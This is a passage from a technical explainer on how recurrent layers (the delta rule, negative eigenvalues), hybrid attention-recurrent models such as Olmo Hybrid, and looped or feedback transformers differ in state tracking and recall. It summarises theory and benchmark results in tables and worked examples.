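With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$, the write erases the old value and the read returns 2. With $\beta_t = 0.5$, the read returns 3, halfway between the old and new values. For any key orthogonal to $k_t$, the terms containing $k_t^\top$ are zero, so the write only scales that key's value by $\alpha_t$.

Mamba-2, an earlier design, has only the gate. The next table shows what each rule does to a memory that holds x = 4 and y = 7 under orthogonal keys when the next token sets x to 2.

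| Update rule | x afterwards | y afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 6 | 7 |
| Mamba-2, fading the memory by half | 4 | 3.5 |
| Mamba-2, clearing the memory | 2 | 0 |
| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | 7 |

The gate is still useful when a text changes subject and most of the memory is out of date, because the delta rule alone would have to remove the old entries one key at a time.

Merging full matrices for every token would take a lot of computation, and DeltaNet attracted little interest until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) described a more efficient method. After $r$ tokens, the combined erasing matrix has the form $I - \sum_{i \le r} w_i k_i^\top$, so the software can store $r$ pairs of vectors instead of a full matrix. It processes the tokens within a chunk together and passes the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks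 of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens takes 128 sequential steps. Yang and colleagues extended the method to include the gate.

### Why S4 and Mamba share the transformer's limit

Recurrence alone does not make a layer good at tracking state. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models, lie in TC0 under the same assumptions about precision and depth that place transformers there. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, neither model can track five objects through arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles.

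In S4, the matrix $A$ is the same for every token. An input from 50 tokens ago has been multiplied by $A$ 50 times, so the layer only needs powers of $A$, which constant-depth circuits can compute. In Mamba, the matrix changes with the token but is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. The state after a long text is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by the factors of all later tokens. Constant-depth circuits can compute this too, because they can multiply and add long lists of ordinary numbers.

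A swap has to move a value from one place in the state to another, which a diagonal matrix can't do. The order of swaps also matters, but diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. Merrill and colleagues found in 2024 that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, failed to learn to track shuffles of five objects when the number of layers was fixed. A single linear layer learned the task when its matrix was full and depended on the input token. They left open whether such a layer would be practical in a large language model.

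### How a negative sign produces a swap

The delta rule gives a cheap matrix that isn't diagonal, and a small change lets it swap values. Suppose a state holds $a = 3$ and $b = 7$ side by side, and a token produces the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and no new value. With $\alpha = 1$, the update multiplies the state by

$$I - \beta k k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - \beta/2 & \beta/2 \\ \beta/2 & 1 - \beta/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

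This keeps the sum of the two values at 10 and multiplies their difference by $1 - \beta$. With $\beta = 0$, nothing changes. With $\beta = 1$, both values become 5, so their original order is lost. With $\beta = 2$, the difference changes sign, which swaps the values and makes the state (7, 3).

The factor $1 - \beta$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix, the amount by which the matrix scales the state along one direction. The original DeltaNet keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the difference but never reverse it. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proposed letting $\beta$ go up to 2. This adds no computation, and the matrix still cannot amplify the state, because no eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value.

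The first section's program starts with a, b and c at 3, 7 and 5 and swaps a with b, then b with c. The keys $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ turn the state into (7, 3, 5) and then (7, 5, 3), and the same keys work whatever the values are. The program's last line copies b into a, which a single layer that stores the variables this way can't do. If b is 1 and the other values are 0, copying turns (0, 1, 0) into the longer vector (1, 1, 0), and the update can't lengthen the state without writing a new value. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a stack of layers with several such updates per token can track any finite system, although the number of layers in their construction can grow exponentially with the number of states.

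Negative eigenvalues also let a recurrent layer track the light switch. If each flip multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1, a state that starts at 0 becomes 1, then 0, then 1. If the eigenvalues are all positive, repeating the update makes the state settle or keep growing in one direction. Grazzi and colleagues used this to prove that a linear recurrent network of finite precision cannot track the switch at every sequence length without a negative or complex eigenvalue.

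They trained small models on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 means chance accuracy, 1 means perfect accuracy, and each score is the best of three runs.

| Model | Light switch | Arithmetic with remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0.02 | 0.31 |
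| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Mamba's diagonal update can track the on/off switch, because a single number can change sign. It can't do all arithmetic with remainders, such as tracking a count's remainder after division by three, which requires a rotation that a diagonal matrix of real numbers can't perform.

Shuffles of five objects were harder to learn. When each token was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully. When a token could be any shuffle, the models trained on sequences of length 32, but none got whole sequences right even at length 30. A shuffle of five objects can take four swaps, and a DeltaNet layer makes at most one per token. Spreading each shuffle over four tokens fixed much of the problem. A five-layer model trained on 64-token sequences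 then stayed accurate to about 200 tokens, or 50 shuffles.

### Other ways to get richer updates

Several designs extend the update in other ways.

| Design | What it does differently |
|---|---|
| DeltaProduct | Applies several delta-rule updates for each token, so four swaps can make any shuffle of five objects |
| RWKV-7 | Fades each part of the state at its own rate and uses an erasing matrix that need not be symmetric |
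| PaTH attention | Keeps a transformer's cache, but changes how well a query matches a key according to the tokens between them |
| Mamba-3 | Keeps a diagonal update, but multiplies by complex numbers |

PaTH attention is a transformer method rather than a recurrent layer. For each token, it computes a matrix like the one that performs a swap. Before scoring how well a key matches the query, it multiplies together the matrices of all tokens between them. Later tokens can therefore affect which stored value attention selects, but they don't change the value itself.

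In Mamba-3, multiplying by a complex number can rotate part of the state. A clock with five positions needs a rotation of 72 degrees per step, so adding 3 means rotating by 216 degrees. But these rotations give the same result in any order. According to *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), one layer of this type cannot track updates whose order matters. Several layers can track some soluble systems, and which ones depends on the number of layers. In practice, such models often fail to learn a rule that works on longer sequences, even for shuffles of three objects.

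Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that four layers of RWKV-7 or DeltaNet can multiply any sequence of 3 × 3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1. They also trained models on sequences of up to 100 matrices and tested them on up to 300. When the answers were remainders, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet were nearly perfect at the training lengths and lost only some accuracy beyond them, while the transformer and Mamba did poorly at every length.

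Large models don't always use the full update. Merrill, Li and colleagues note in *Olmo Hybrid* that the GDN layers in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 leave out negative eigenvalues, which their own model includes.

### What rounding changes

Omitting negative eigenvalues limits GDN less than the 2024 theory suggested. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that GDN without them can handle every system in which updates replace values with new ones from the text. One layer can store the latest of several values by setting $\beta$ to 1 for each assignment and to 0 for every other token. Stacks of such layers can handle every system at the aperiodic level.

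The paper also shows that this version of GDN can follow the light switch after all. The 2024 proof assumed exact multiplication, but computers round. The example uses the key $k = (-3, 4)/5$ with $\beta = 1$, so each flip multiplies the state by

$$I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds each product before adding. The table gives the state in units of 1/25.

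| Number of flips | Exact arithmetic | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 8) | (9, 8) |
| 1 | (9.6, 7.2) | (10, 7) |
| 2 | (9.6, 7.2) | (9, 8) |
| 3 | (9.6, 7.2) | (10, 7) |

In exact arithmetic, the state stops changing after the first flip, but with rounding it alternates forever, so the difference between the two numbers shows whether the light is on.

This example depends on a particular way of rounding, and it does not show that trained networks use anything similar. But it fits the paper's otherwise puzzling finding that, in training experiments, GDN without negative eigenvalues also mastered updates such as `x = x + 5`. Only swaps clearly needed negative eigenvalues. The exact set of systems that GDN can track without them is still unknown.

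### Where nonlinear layers stay ahead

*Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, November 2026) found much weaker state tracking in linear recurrent layers. The study trained 24 architectures under the same conditions on 16 small tasks, with 100,000 examples per task. Two of the tasks tested state tracking. One was to keep a running total on a clock with ten positions, and the other was to compose shuffles of five objects. Both used sequences of 128 tokens, and the model had to give the current state after every token in one pass.

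The attention models and the linear recurrent models scored near zero on both tasks. The LSTM and the GRU, both older nonlinear networks, did much better.

The gap may be smaller than the scores suggest, because a sequence counted as correct only if all 128 answers were right. A model that got 95% of its answers right, with independent errors, would score about 0.1%. The models were also tiny, with 140,000 to 215,000 parameters and mostly two layers, and the DeltaProduct model ran without negative eigenvalues. Even without these limitations, theory predicts trouble on the shuffling task, because every shuffle in it except "do nothing" takes two or four swaps, and a single DeltaNet update can make at most one.

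None of this fully explains the result, since the LSTM and GRU were scored the same way and were about the same size. PaTH attention, whose updates can include swaps, also scored near zero. The GDN models that did so well in the four-level benchmark had 275 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as the models in this test, and read each swap as several lines of text. The most likely explanation is that linear layers can learn to track state but need more parameters, or simpler updates, than nonlinear ones.

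Nonlinear layers can also solve some problems that linear ones apparently can't at any size. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a list of one-way links between numbered points. Each point has at most one outgoing link, and the links are sorted by starting point. The task is to decide whether following the links from one point leads to another.

A nonlinear layer only has to store the current point. When it reads a link that starts there, it moves to the link's end, and it ignores all other links. Its update therefore depends on comparing the state with the token, whereas in a linear layer the token alone determines $A_t$ and $b_t$. A linear layer can give each point its own place in the state if the number of points is fixed, but here that number grows with the input. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues prove that linear layers cannot solve this task at every size, under an assumption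 about how deep the circuits for it must be.

In one experiment, a nonlinear network, a transformer, Mamba, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet all learned the task with up to 100 points. With up to 300 points, only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect, while the others lost much of their accuracy.

### The price of a fixed-size state

All recurrent layers have weaker recall because their state is compact. In the overwriting example, x and y kept separate values because their keys were at right angles. Keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 numbers, so each head can have at most 96 keys at right angles to one another. Beyond that, keys overlap, and writing under one changes what the layer reads under others.

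For example, suppose the keys for x and y have length 1 and an overlap of $k_x \cdot k_y = 0.5$, and the memory again returns 4 for x and 7 for y. Overwriting x with 2 changes y by $0.5 \times (2 - 4) = -1$, so the memory returns 6 for y although the program never changed y. A transformer's cache avoids this error by keeping a separate entry for every token, but it uses much more memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one ordinary attention layer in the configuration of Olmo 3 stores about 67 million numbers, while a GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 regardless of the text's length.

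Yang and colleagues measured how well models with 1.3 billion parameters could find a number hidden in unrelated text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Length of text | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 100.0 | 99.8 | 92.2 | 29.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 56.2 | 17.0 |

The delta rule only partly solves the problem. Grazzi and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison that includes a transformer of the same size, trained on the same amount of text.

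| Task | Transformer | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from web pages | 66.6 | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Extracting facts from medical-device documents | 27.4 | 6.2 | 17.2 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 31.5 | 35.2 | 37.4 |

The transformer did much better at extracting facts, although it did worst at answering questions about a passage.

Zuhri and colleagues found the same weakness in their tiny models, whose states they deliberately made smaller than the sequences. In the recall tasks, the models read a list of key-value pairs and then had to give the values of 32 keys. Ordinary attention did best, and some delta-rule layers came close. Most diagonal layers did poorly, as did the LSTM and the GRU, which had tracked state best.

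## Do models that mix attention with recurrent layers perform better?

Recurrent layers that track state well lose details of a long text, while attention keeps the details but tracks state poorly. A hybrid model stacks both kinds of layer, often with one attention layer for every three recurrent ones.

Even a few attention layers can greatly improve recall. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters using Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a variant of GDN that can fade each part of its memory at its own rate. The model with KDA in every layer scored 30.4% on extracting facts from medical-device documents, while the model with attention in every fourth layer scored 64.8%. Both averaged about 54% on nine tests of common sense and general knowledge.

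### A task that needs both

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues define a problem called state-based recall. A program stores a list, swaps variables that hold positions in the list, and then uses one of them to look up an entry. Here is a small case:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 5, 0, 2, 7, 3
a, c = c, a
c, e = e, c
a, c = c, a
print(bits[a])
```

Positions count from zero. The program prints 0, but a model that ignored the swaps would look up position 5 and output 1. A hybrid can get the right answer by filling in either of the last two columns of this table.

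| After | Positions held by a, b, c, d, e | List entries at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 0, 2, 7, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Swapping a and c | 2, 0, 5, 7, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Swapping c and e | 2, 0, 3, 7, 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Swapping a and c | 3, 0, 2, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve the problem at every length while switching between layer types only once, whichever type comes first. If the recurrent layers come first, they track the positions, and attention then fetches the entry at position 3. If attention comes first, it fetches all five entries at the start, and the recurrent layers then apply the swaps to them.

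Neither type of layer can do this alone. If the list contains a single 1, the answer shows whether variable a ended up with the position of that 1, so a transformer that solved every case could follow an object through any series of swaps. No transformer of fixed depth can do that if TC0 ≠ NC1. The limit on recurrent networks doesn't depend on a conjecture. The list comes before the information about which entry matters, so a recurrent network has to store all $n$ bits, and they don't fit into a state whose size grows only with $\log n$.

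The proof uses GDN with negative eigenvalues, which make swaps possible, and the idealized attention that averages only the best-matching tokens. Like the earlier limit on transformers, the result covers only a single pass and doesn't give a length at which real models fail. For example, a GDN layer in Olmo Hybrid can store far more than a list of 1,000 bits.

A second theorem covers models that can add blank tokens to the input to make room for more computation. With these tokens, hybrids of fixed depth can solve every problem in a standard version of NC1, including evaluating any logical formula, while transformers remain in TC0. In the proof, attention uses Barrington's translation to rewrite the problem as a series of rearrangements of five objects, and the GDN layers compute the result.

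Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on programs like the one above. The programs included lines that revealed the state along the way, so the models got more feedback than ordinary code gives. The table shows accuracy at the largest problem size, with 128 swaps, 128 list entries, or both.

| Model | Swaps only | Lookup only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Fell quickly with more swaps | Nearly perfect | Fell with size |
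| GDN only | Nearly perfect | 68% | Fell with size |
| Hybrid | Nearly perfect | 100% | Nearly perfect |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

These results don't show whether hybrids are better language models. The most closely matched large comparison is between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with about seven billion parameters each. In Olmo 3, one layer in four uses full attention and the others attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those limited layers with GDN layers that include negative eigenvalues. It also has 30 heads per layer instead of 32, which makes the two models about equal in size and training speed.

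Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. It reached the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer.

The hybrid and Olmo 3 are closely but not exactly matched. The hybrid trained on 5.5 trillion tokens and Olmo 3 on 5.93 trillion, according to the model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. The hybrid also used a newer data mix and a different learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends in early runs with the old data, but the new mix may account for some of the 49%.

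The next table gives average scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

| Area | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
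| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid's advantage in code is under one point, and on a separate coding test that the developers had held back, it scored 17.7 while the comparison model scored 17.8. These results count somewhat against the theory, because code is the main example of a task that needs both recall and state tracking. However, the tests mostly involve writing short programs, which may require little tracking.

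The hybrid did much better on RULER, the recall test for long texts. Its developers tried two ways to prepare it for longer inputs. YaRN, which Olmo 3 also used, rescales the signals that mark token positions, and DroPE removes them.

| Length of text | Olmo 3, YaRN | Hybrid, YaRN | Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

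At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 6 points higher than Olmo 3 when both used the same method, and 14 points higher when the hybrid used DroPE. Merrill and colleagues don't report Olmo 3 with DroPE, so the larger figure combines two changes. Recurrent layers surprisingly helped with recall, probably because they replaced layers that could attend to only 4,096 tokens. Olmo 3 did better at 4,000 tokens, where its limited layers could attend to nearly the whole text.

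### Trouble after pretraining

Olmo Hybrid kept its lead over Olmo 3 in knowledge after further training in reasoning and following instructions, but it fell behind on hard math. After training on long reasoning examples, it scored 80.5% on MMLU against 74.9% for Olmo 3, but 55.2% against 57.6% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest. After the final stage, which trained both models to answer without long reasoning, it solved 10.1% of the 2024 AIME problems, while Olmo 3 solved 23.5%. The developers had reused training data prepared for Olmo 3 and expect that data chosen for the hybrid would help.

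The hybrid's scores fell sharply unless the developers turned off compilation, a software optimization, and turning it off reduced the hybrid's speed to between half and nine tenths of the transformer's. The developers suspect that compilation slightly changes the rounding and that the errors build up as the recurrent state passes from token to token. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers restored similar scores with compilation on, and later software changes recovered much of the lost speed.

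### Why might state tracking help with other tasks?

MMLU doesn't ask anyone to follow swaps, so Merrill and colleagues needed to explain why layers that can do so would help. They first measured how the advantage changes with scale. They trained transformers, GDN models and hybrids at seven sizes, up to about a billion parameters, with the same data and settings. Then they fitted each type's loss, or average prediction error, to

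$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the only clear difference between hybrids and transformers was in $B$, which was 83.7 for hybrids and 94.9 for transformers. To make the last term equally small, a hybrid needs $(83.7/94.9)^{1/0.22} \approx 0.57$ times as many tokens. These runs had no differences in data or schedule, so they are better evidence for the architecture than the 49% figure.

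Their explanation treats language as a huge collection of small tasks, some common and some rare. A model learns a task once it has seen enough examples of it. If its layers can express the task exactly, it needs $T$ examples. If not, it has to memorize many cases, which takes a larger number, $T'$. When a share $\epsilon$ of the tasks is of this harder kind, and the model eventually learns both kinds equally well,

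$$B \propto (1-\epsilon)\,T^{\beta} + \epsilon\,T'^{\beta}$$

Suppose the hybrid can express every task, and a transformer needs 1,000 times as many examples for the tasks it can't express. Since $1000^{0.22} \approx 4.6$, the measured gap in $B$ would follow if those tasks made up about 4% of the total.

The theory doesn't easily explain the MMLU results, though. It predicts gains on unrelated tasks because a model that memorizes fewer cases has more parameters left for other tasks. But the fits showed no clear difference in how well the two types of model use parameters, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that a version in which only the number of examples differs fits best. In that version, no parameters are freed, so MMLU should improve only if it contains tasks that transformers can't express.

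### Is state tracking the cause?

Ai2 wrote in its announcement of the model that the gains "appear to be a property of the architecture". The matched runs support this, but the architecture changed in several ways at once. Merrill and colleagues tested some of these changes separately in models with about a billion parameters. The scores below, in bits per byte, measure how poorly a model predicts text from math, code and question-answering tests, so lower is better.

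| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| GDN only | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 with attention | 0.698 |
| GDN with attention | 0.669 |
| GDN with attention, no negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |

Removing negative eigenvalues ruined the small hybrids' ability to follow swaps but did no harm here. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Olmo Hybrid also did no better than guessing on StateBench's swaps, so an ability to follow swaps can't have raised its other scores. Simpler kinds of tracking may still have helped, because GDN without negative eigenvalues can replace an old value with a new one.

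Mamba-2's poor scores at this size fit the theory, since Mamba has the same theoretical limit as a transformer. But the Mamba-2 hybrids beat transformers at all six smaller sizes, which the theory does not explain.

Siems and colleagues changed KDA so that a single update can rotate part of the state. One-layer models with this change tracked shuffles of three objects on sequences far longer than those in training, while ordinary KDA models did not. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the change barely affected language scores. For models without attention layers, the average was 54.1% with or without the change. For models with some attention layers, it was 54.4% with the change and 53.9% without it.

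Alibaba's Qwen team compared three designs with 25 billion parameters in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The two hybrids used full attention in one layer out of four. In the remaining layers, one hybrid used attention limited to 128 tokens, and the other used GDN without negative eigenvalues.

| Design | Average of nine tests | EvalPlus (code) | MultiPL-E (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
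| Full attention | 49.9 | 51.0 | 39.7 |
| Mostly short-range attention | 51.2 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| Mostly GDN | 53.8 | 49.7 | 47.5 |

The short-range design, which has no recurrence, achieved about a third of the GDN design's gain over full attention. The GDN design was the best of the three on one coding test and the worst on the other. The Qwen team cautions that these results don't show which component caused each improvement.

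Recurrent layers seem to help more with some tokens than with others. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, measured how much probability Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid gave to each actual next token. On average, the hybrid gave about 3.9% more probability to content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more to function words, such as "the" and "of". Its advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and nearly disappeared when the text repeated a long earlier passage.

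They suggest that recurrent layers help a model follow the people and things in a text, but write that they don't know whether this is the explanation. A better model could show the same pattern simply because content words are harder to predict and leave more room for improvement. The pattern remained after they adjusted for difficulty, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out.

Their controlled tests don't settle the question either. One test introduced two people with different roles, added up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and checked which pronoun the model preferred for a given role. Another asked which of two entities had a certain attribute. The hybrid did better on both, but nothing changed between the introduction and the question, so the tests measured recall, though of a kind where a running summary is useful.

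Recurrent layers might also help attention find information. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) had hybrids read a text, then reset either the attention cache or the recurrent state before the question. It concludes that the model can't use the recurrent state to look up particular items. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids that retrieve successfully, the recurrent layers help build the query that attention uses. State-based recall divides the work similarly, with one kind of layer working out the position and the other fetching the entry, but help with building queries could be useful even when nothing in the text changes.

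### Hybrids in released models

Hybrids are now common among open models. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 were the first to use GDN or KDA, all without negative eigenvalues. More followed in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026) is built on KDA, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses three GDN layers for every attention layer. Siems and colleagues list others that use KDA, including GLM-5.3-Flash, Ling-3.0-flash and Solar Open 2.

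Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training resources as Kimi K2 did. That figure also reflects a new way of passing information between layers, changes to the feedforward networks, and better data, so it is weak evidence of how much KDA helps by itself.

This adoption is weak evidence that state tracking matters in practice, because hybrids also take less time and memory to run. A model spends much of its generation time reading the attention cache, and a recurrent state is much smaller. The Qwen team gives this as its reason for using GDN layers, and it keeps some full attention because a fixed-size state can't reproduce every detail. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* points out that IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Nemotron models use Mamba for their recurrent layers. These models save memory, but in theory they can't follow swaps any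 better than a transformer.

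## What happens when later layers feed back into earlier ones?

In a hybrid model, each recurrent layer passes its state only to itself at the next token. If the late layers compute something, such as which kind of bank Fred drove to, the early layers at the next token can't use it unless the model outputs it as text. Several designs from 2026 make such results available by copying a vector from a late layer at one token into an early layer at the next. Researchers call these designs recurrent, but they also use that word for models that only repeat their layers, and the two kinds of model have very different effects on state tracking.

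### Three directions for recurrence

Mozer and colleagues sort recurrent designs by the direction in which information loops.

| Direction | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The same layers run several times on each token | Looped transformers |
| Steps | A layer passes a state to itself at the next token | Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 |
| Depth and steps | A late layer at one token feeds an early layer at a later token | Feedback Transformer |

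They also classify designs by how many tokens the model reads for each recurrent step. Some models read a whole segment of text and then pass a memory to the next segment. Others, such as Coconut, feed their last vector back as input several times before reading another token.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it recurs over steps or depth. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) recurs over steps. It builds each layer's stored keys and values from that layer's own output, so a layer can read what it computed at the previous token. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read only what the layer below computed at that token. The paper shows that this design can express a running update within one layer, but it does not claim that training would find one.

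### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer with 24 layers and four loops applies 96 layers to each token with the parameters of 24. Each loop finishes before the next begins, so the first loop at one token can't use a result from the end of the fourth loop at the previous token. As in an ordinary transformer, each update that needs the previous result moves the state to a higher layer, but the limit is now 96 layers instead of 24. With a fixed number of loops, the model is a deep transformer whose layers share weights, so the TC0 argument applies to it unchanged.

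A model could avoid this ceiling by running more loops on longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems in which five people hold colored balls and swap them in pairs. The small models trained on problems with 2 to 10 swaps and had to name the ball each person ended up with. The looped models ran one loop for every swap. The table shows how often the models got all five balls right on longer problems, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

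| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One shared layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Four shared layers, twice as wide | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve separate layers, as wide as the four | 38.1% | 0% |

Looping helped a lot, but lack of depth cannot explain the remaining failures. On problems with 20 to 40 swaps, the looped model applied 80 to 160 layers in sequence by reusing its four shared layers, and it still failed almost two thirds of the time. Six rounds of merging are enough for 40 swaps, so even the twelve-layer model was deep enough to solve these problems. With 40 to 80 swaps, every model's accuracy was close to chance.

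The results also depended on the input format. In the best runs, each swap was a single token. When each swap took several tokens, the one-layer model could not learn even the training lengths without information about token positions. With that information, it solved problems of those lengths perfectly but got only 0.3% of the problems with 11 to 19 swaps right. Adding the same position information to the single-token version cut its score on those longer problems from 90.6% to 18.0%. Ordinary text does not provide one token per update, so the best scores probably overstate how well such a model would follow a story.

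Loops in language models may refine a guess rather than track state or carry out a long computation. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) added loops to an already trained model and read out its predictions after each one. The extra loops mostly moved probability among tokens that already ranked near the top.

### A state that lasts from loop to loop

Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, give every token in a looped transformer a second vector that persists between loops. After loop $k$, the model updates this state by

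$$S^{k+1} = g^k \odot S^k + (1 - g^k) \odot P^k$$

where $P^k$ is computed from the loop's output, $g^k$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that also depends on that output, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Where $g^k$ is near 1, the old value stays, and where it is near 0, the new one replaces it. The model then adds the updated state to the input of the next loop.

Each loop can therefore overwrite what an earlier loop stored. However, the model starts each token's state at zero and does not pass it to the next token. The state can hold an intermediate result while the model processes one token, but it cannot by itself track a variable through a program.

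Song and colleagues report gains in language modeling. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops, the extra state lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 7.79 to 7.61. Average accuracy on eight tests rose from 53.3% to 54.3%. In smaller models, the improvement in perplexity grew from 0.14 with three loops to 0.30 with seven. The state slowed text generation by about 1.4%, whereas a fifth loop would have slowed it by 25%.

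One variant of StateLoop also mixes the states of different tokens with a Mamba-2 layer, which adds recurrence over steps. It scored almost exactly the same as a variant that mixes them with attention.

### Why full feedback breaks parallel training

When an ordinary transformer trains on a text, the computer runs layer 1 for all tokens at once, then layer 2, and so on. This works because no layer needs a result from a layer above it. If the last layer feeds the first layer at the next token, the computer has to finish each token before it can start the next. For a model with 24 layers and a text of 8,192 tokens, the number of sequential steps rises from 24 to 24 × 8,192 = 196,608.

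Mozer and colleagues argue that indefinite state tracking always has this drawback. They suggest training the model as an ordinary transformer for most of the run and adding recurrence only near the end.

Generating text is different, because the model already produces one token at a time. It finishes the last layer for one token before starting the next, so feeding that layer's result back takes almost no extra work. Designers of feedback models therefore look for a way to train the model in parallel even though it will later run sequentially.

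### The full-bandwidth transformer, step by step

An ordinary transformer uses its final vector to choose the next token and then discards it. The full-bandwidth transformer, from researchers at Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and Princeton, keeps this vector and combines it with the chosen token. The result becomes the input for the next step:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the final vector from the previous step and $e_t$ is the vector for the new token. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The token thus acts as a gate on the old vector. If $W^H h_{t-1}$ is (2, −1, 4) and the token's gate is (1, 0, 0.5), the next input is (2, 0, 2). In the model the researchers built, these vectors have 1,536 numbers, so they carry far more information back to the bottom of the stack than the identity of one token can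 convey.

For training, the researchers replace the sequential calculation with a few parallel passes over the whole text. The table follows the third token.

| Pass | Input at the third token |
|---|---|
| 1 | The token alone, as in an ordinary transformer |
| 2 | The token combined with the second token's final vector from pass 1 |
| 3 | The token combined with the second token's final vector from pass 2, which already reflects the first token's final vector |

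Each extra pass shifts the final vectors one place to the right and runs all the layers again, for all tokens at once. The model learns to predict the next token after every pass. With $k$ passes, training covers feedback over $k - 1$ tokens.

After training, the model has to repeat the feedback over hundreds or thousands of tokens, far more than it practiced. When the researchers trained a model with one pass on 75% of batches and two passes on the other 25%, it worked at two passes but became unstable beyond that. They then used one pass on 75% of batches, two on 22% and three on 3%. The prediction error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and they found similar stability at 1,000.

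They do not know exactly why so few batches matter so much. One plausible reason is that a two-pass model receives only vectors it computed without feedback during training. It needs at least three passes to learn from vectors that feedback has already shaped, which are the kind it receives when it generates text. The mixture takes 0.75 + 2 × 0.22 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.28 times as much computation as ordinary training.

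### Gains at one billion parameters

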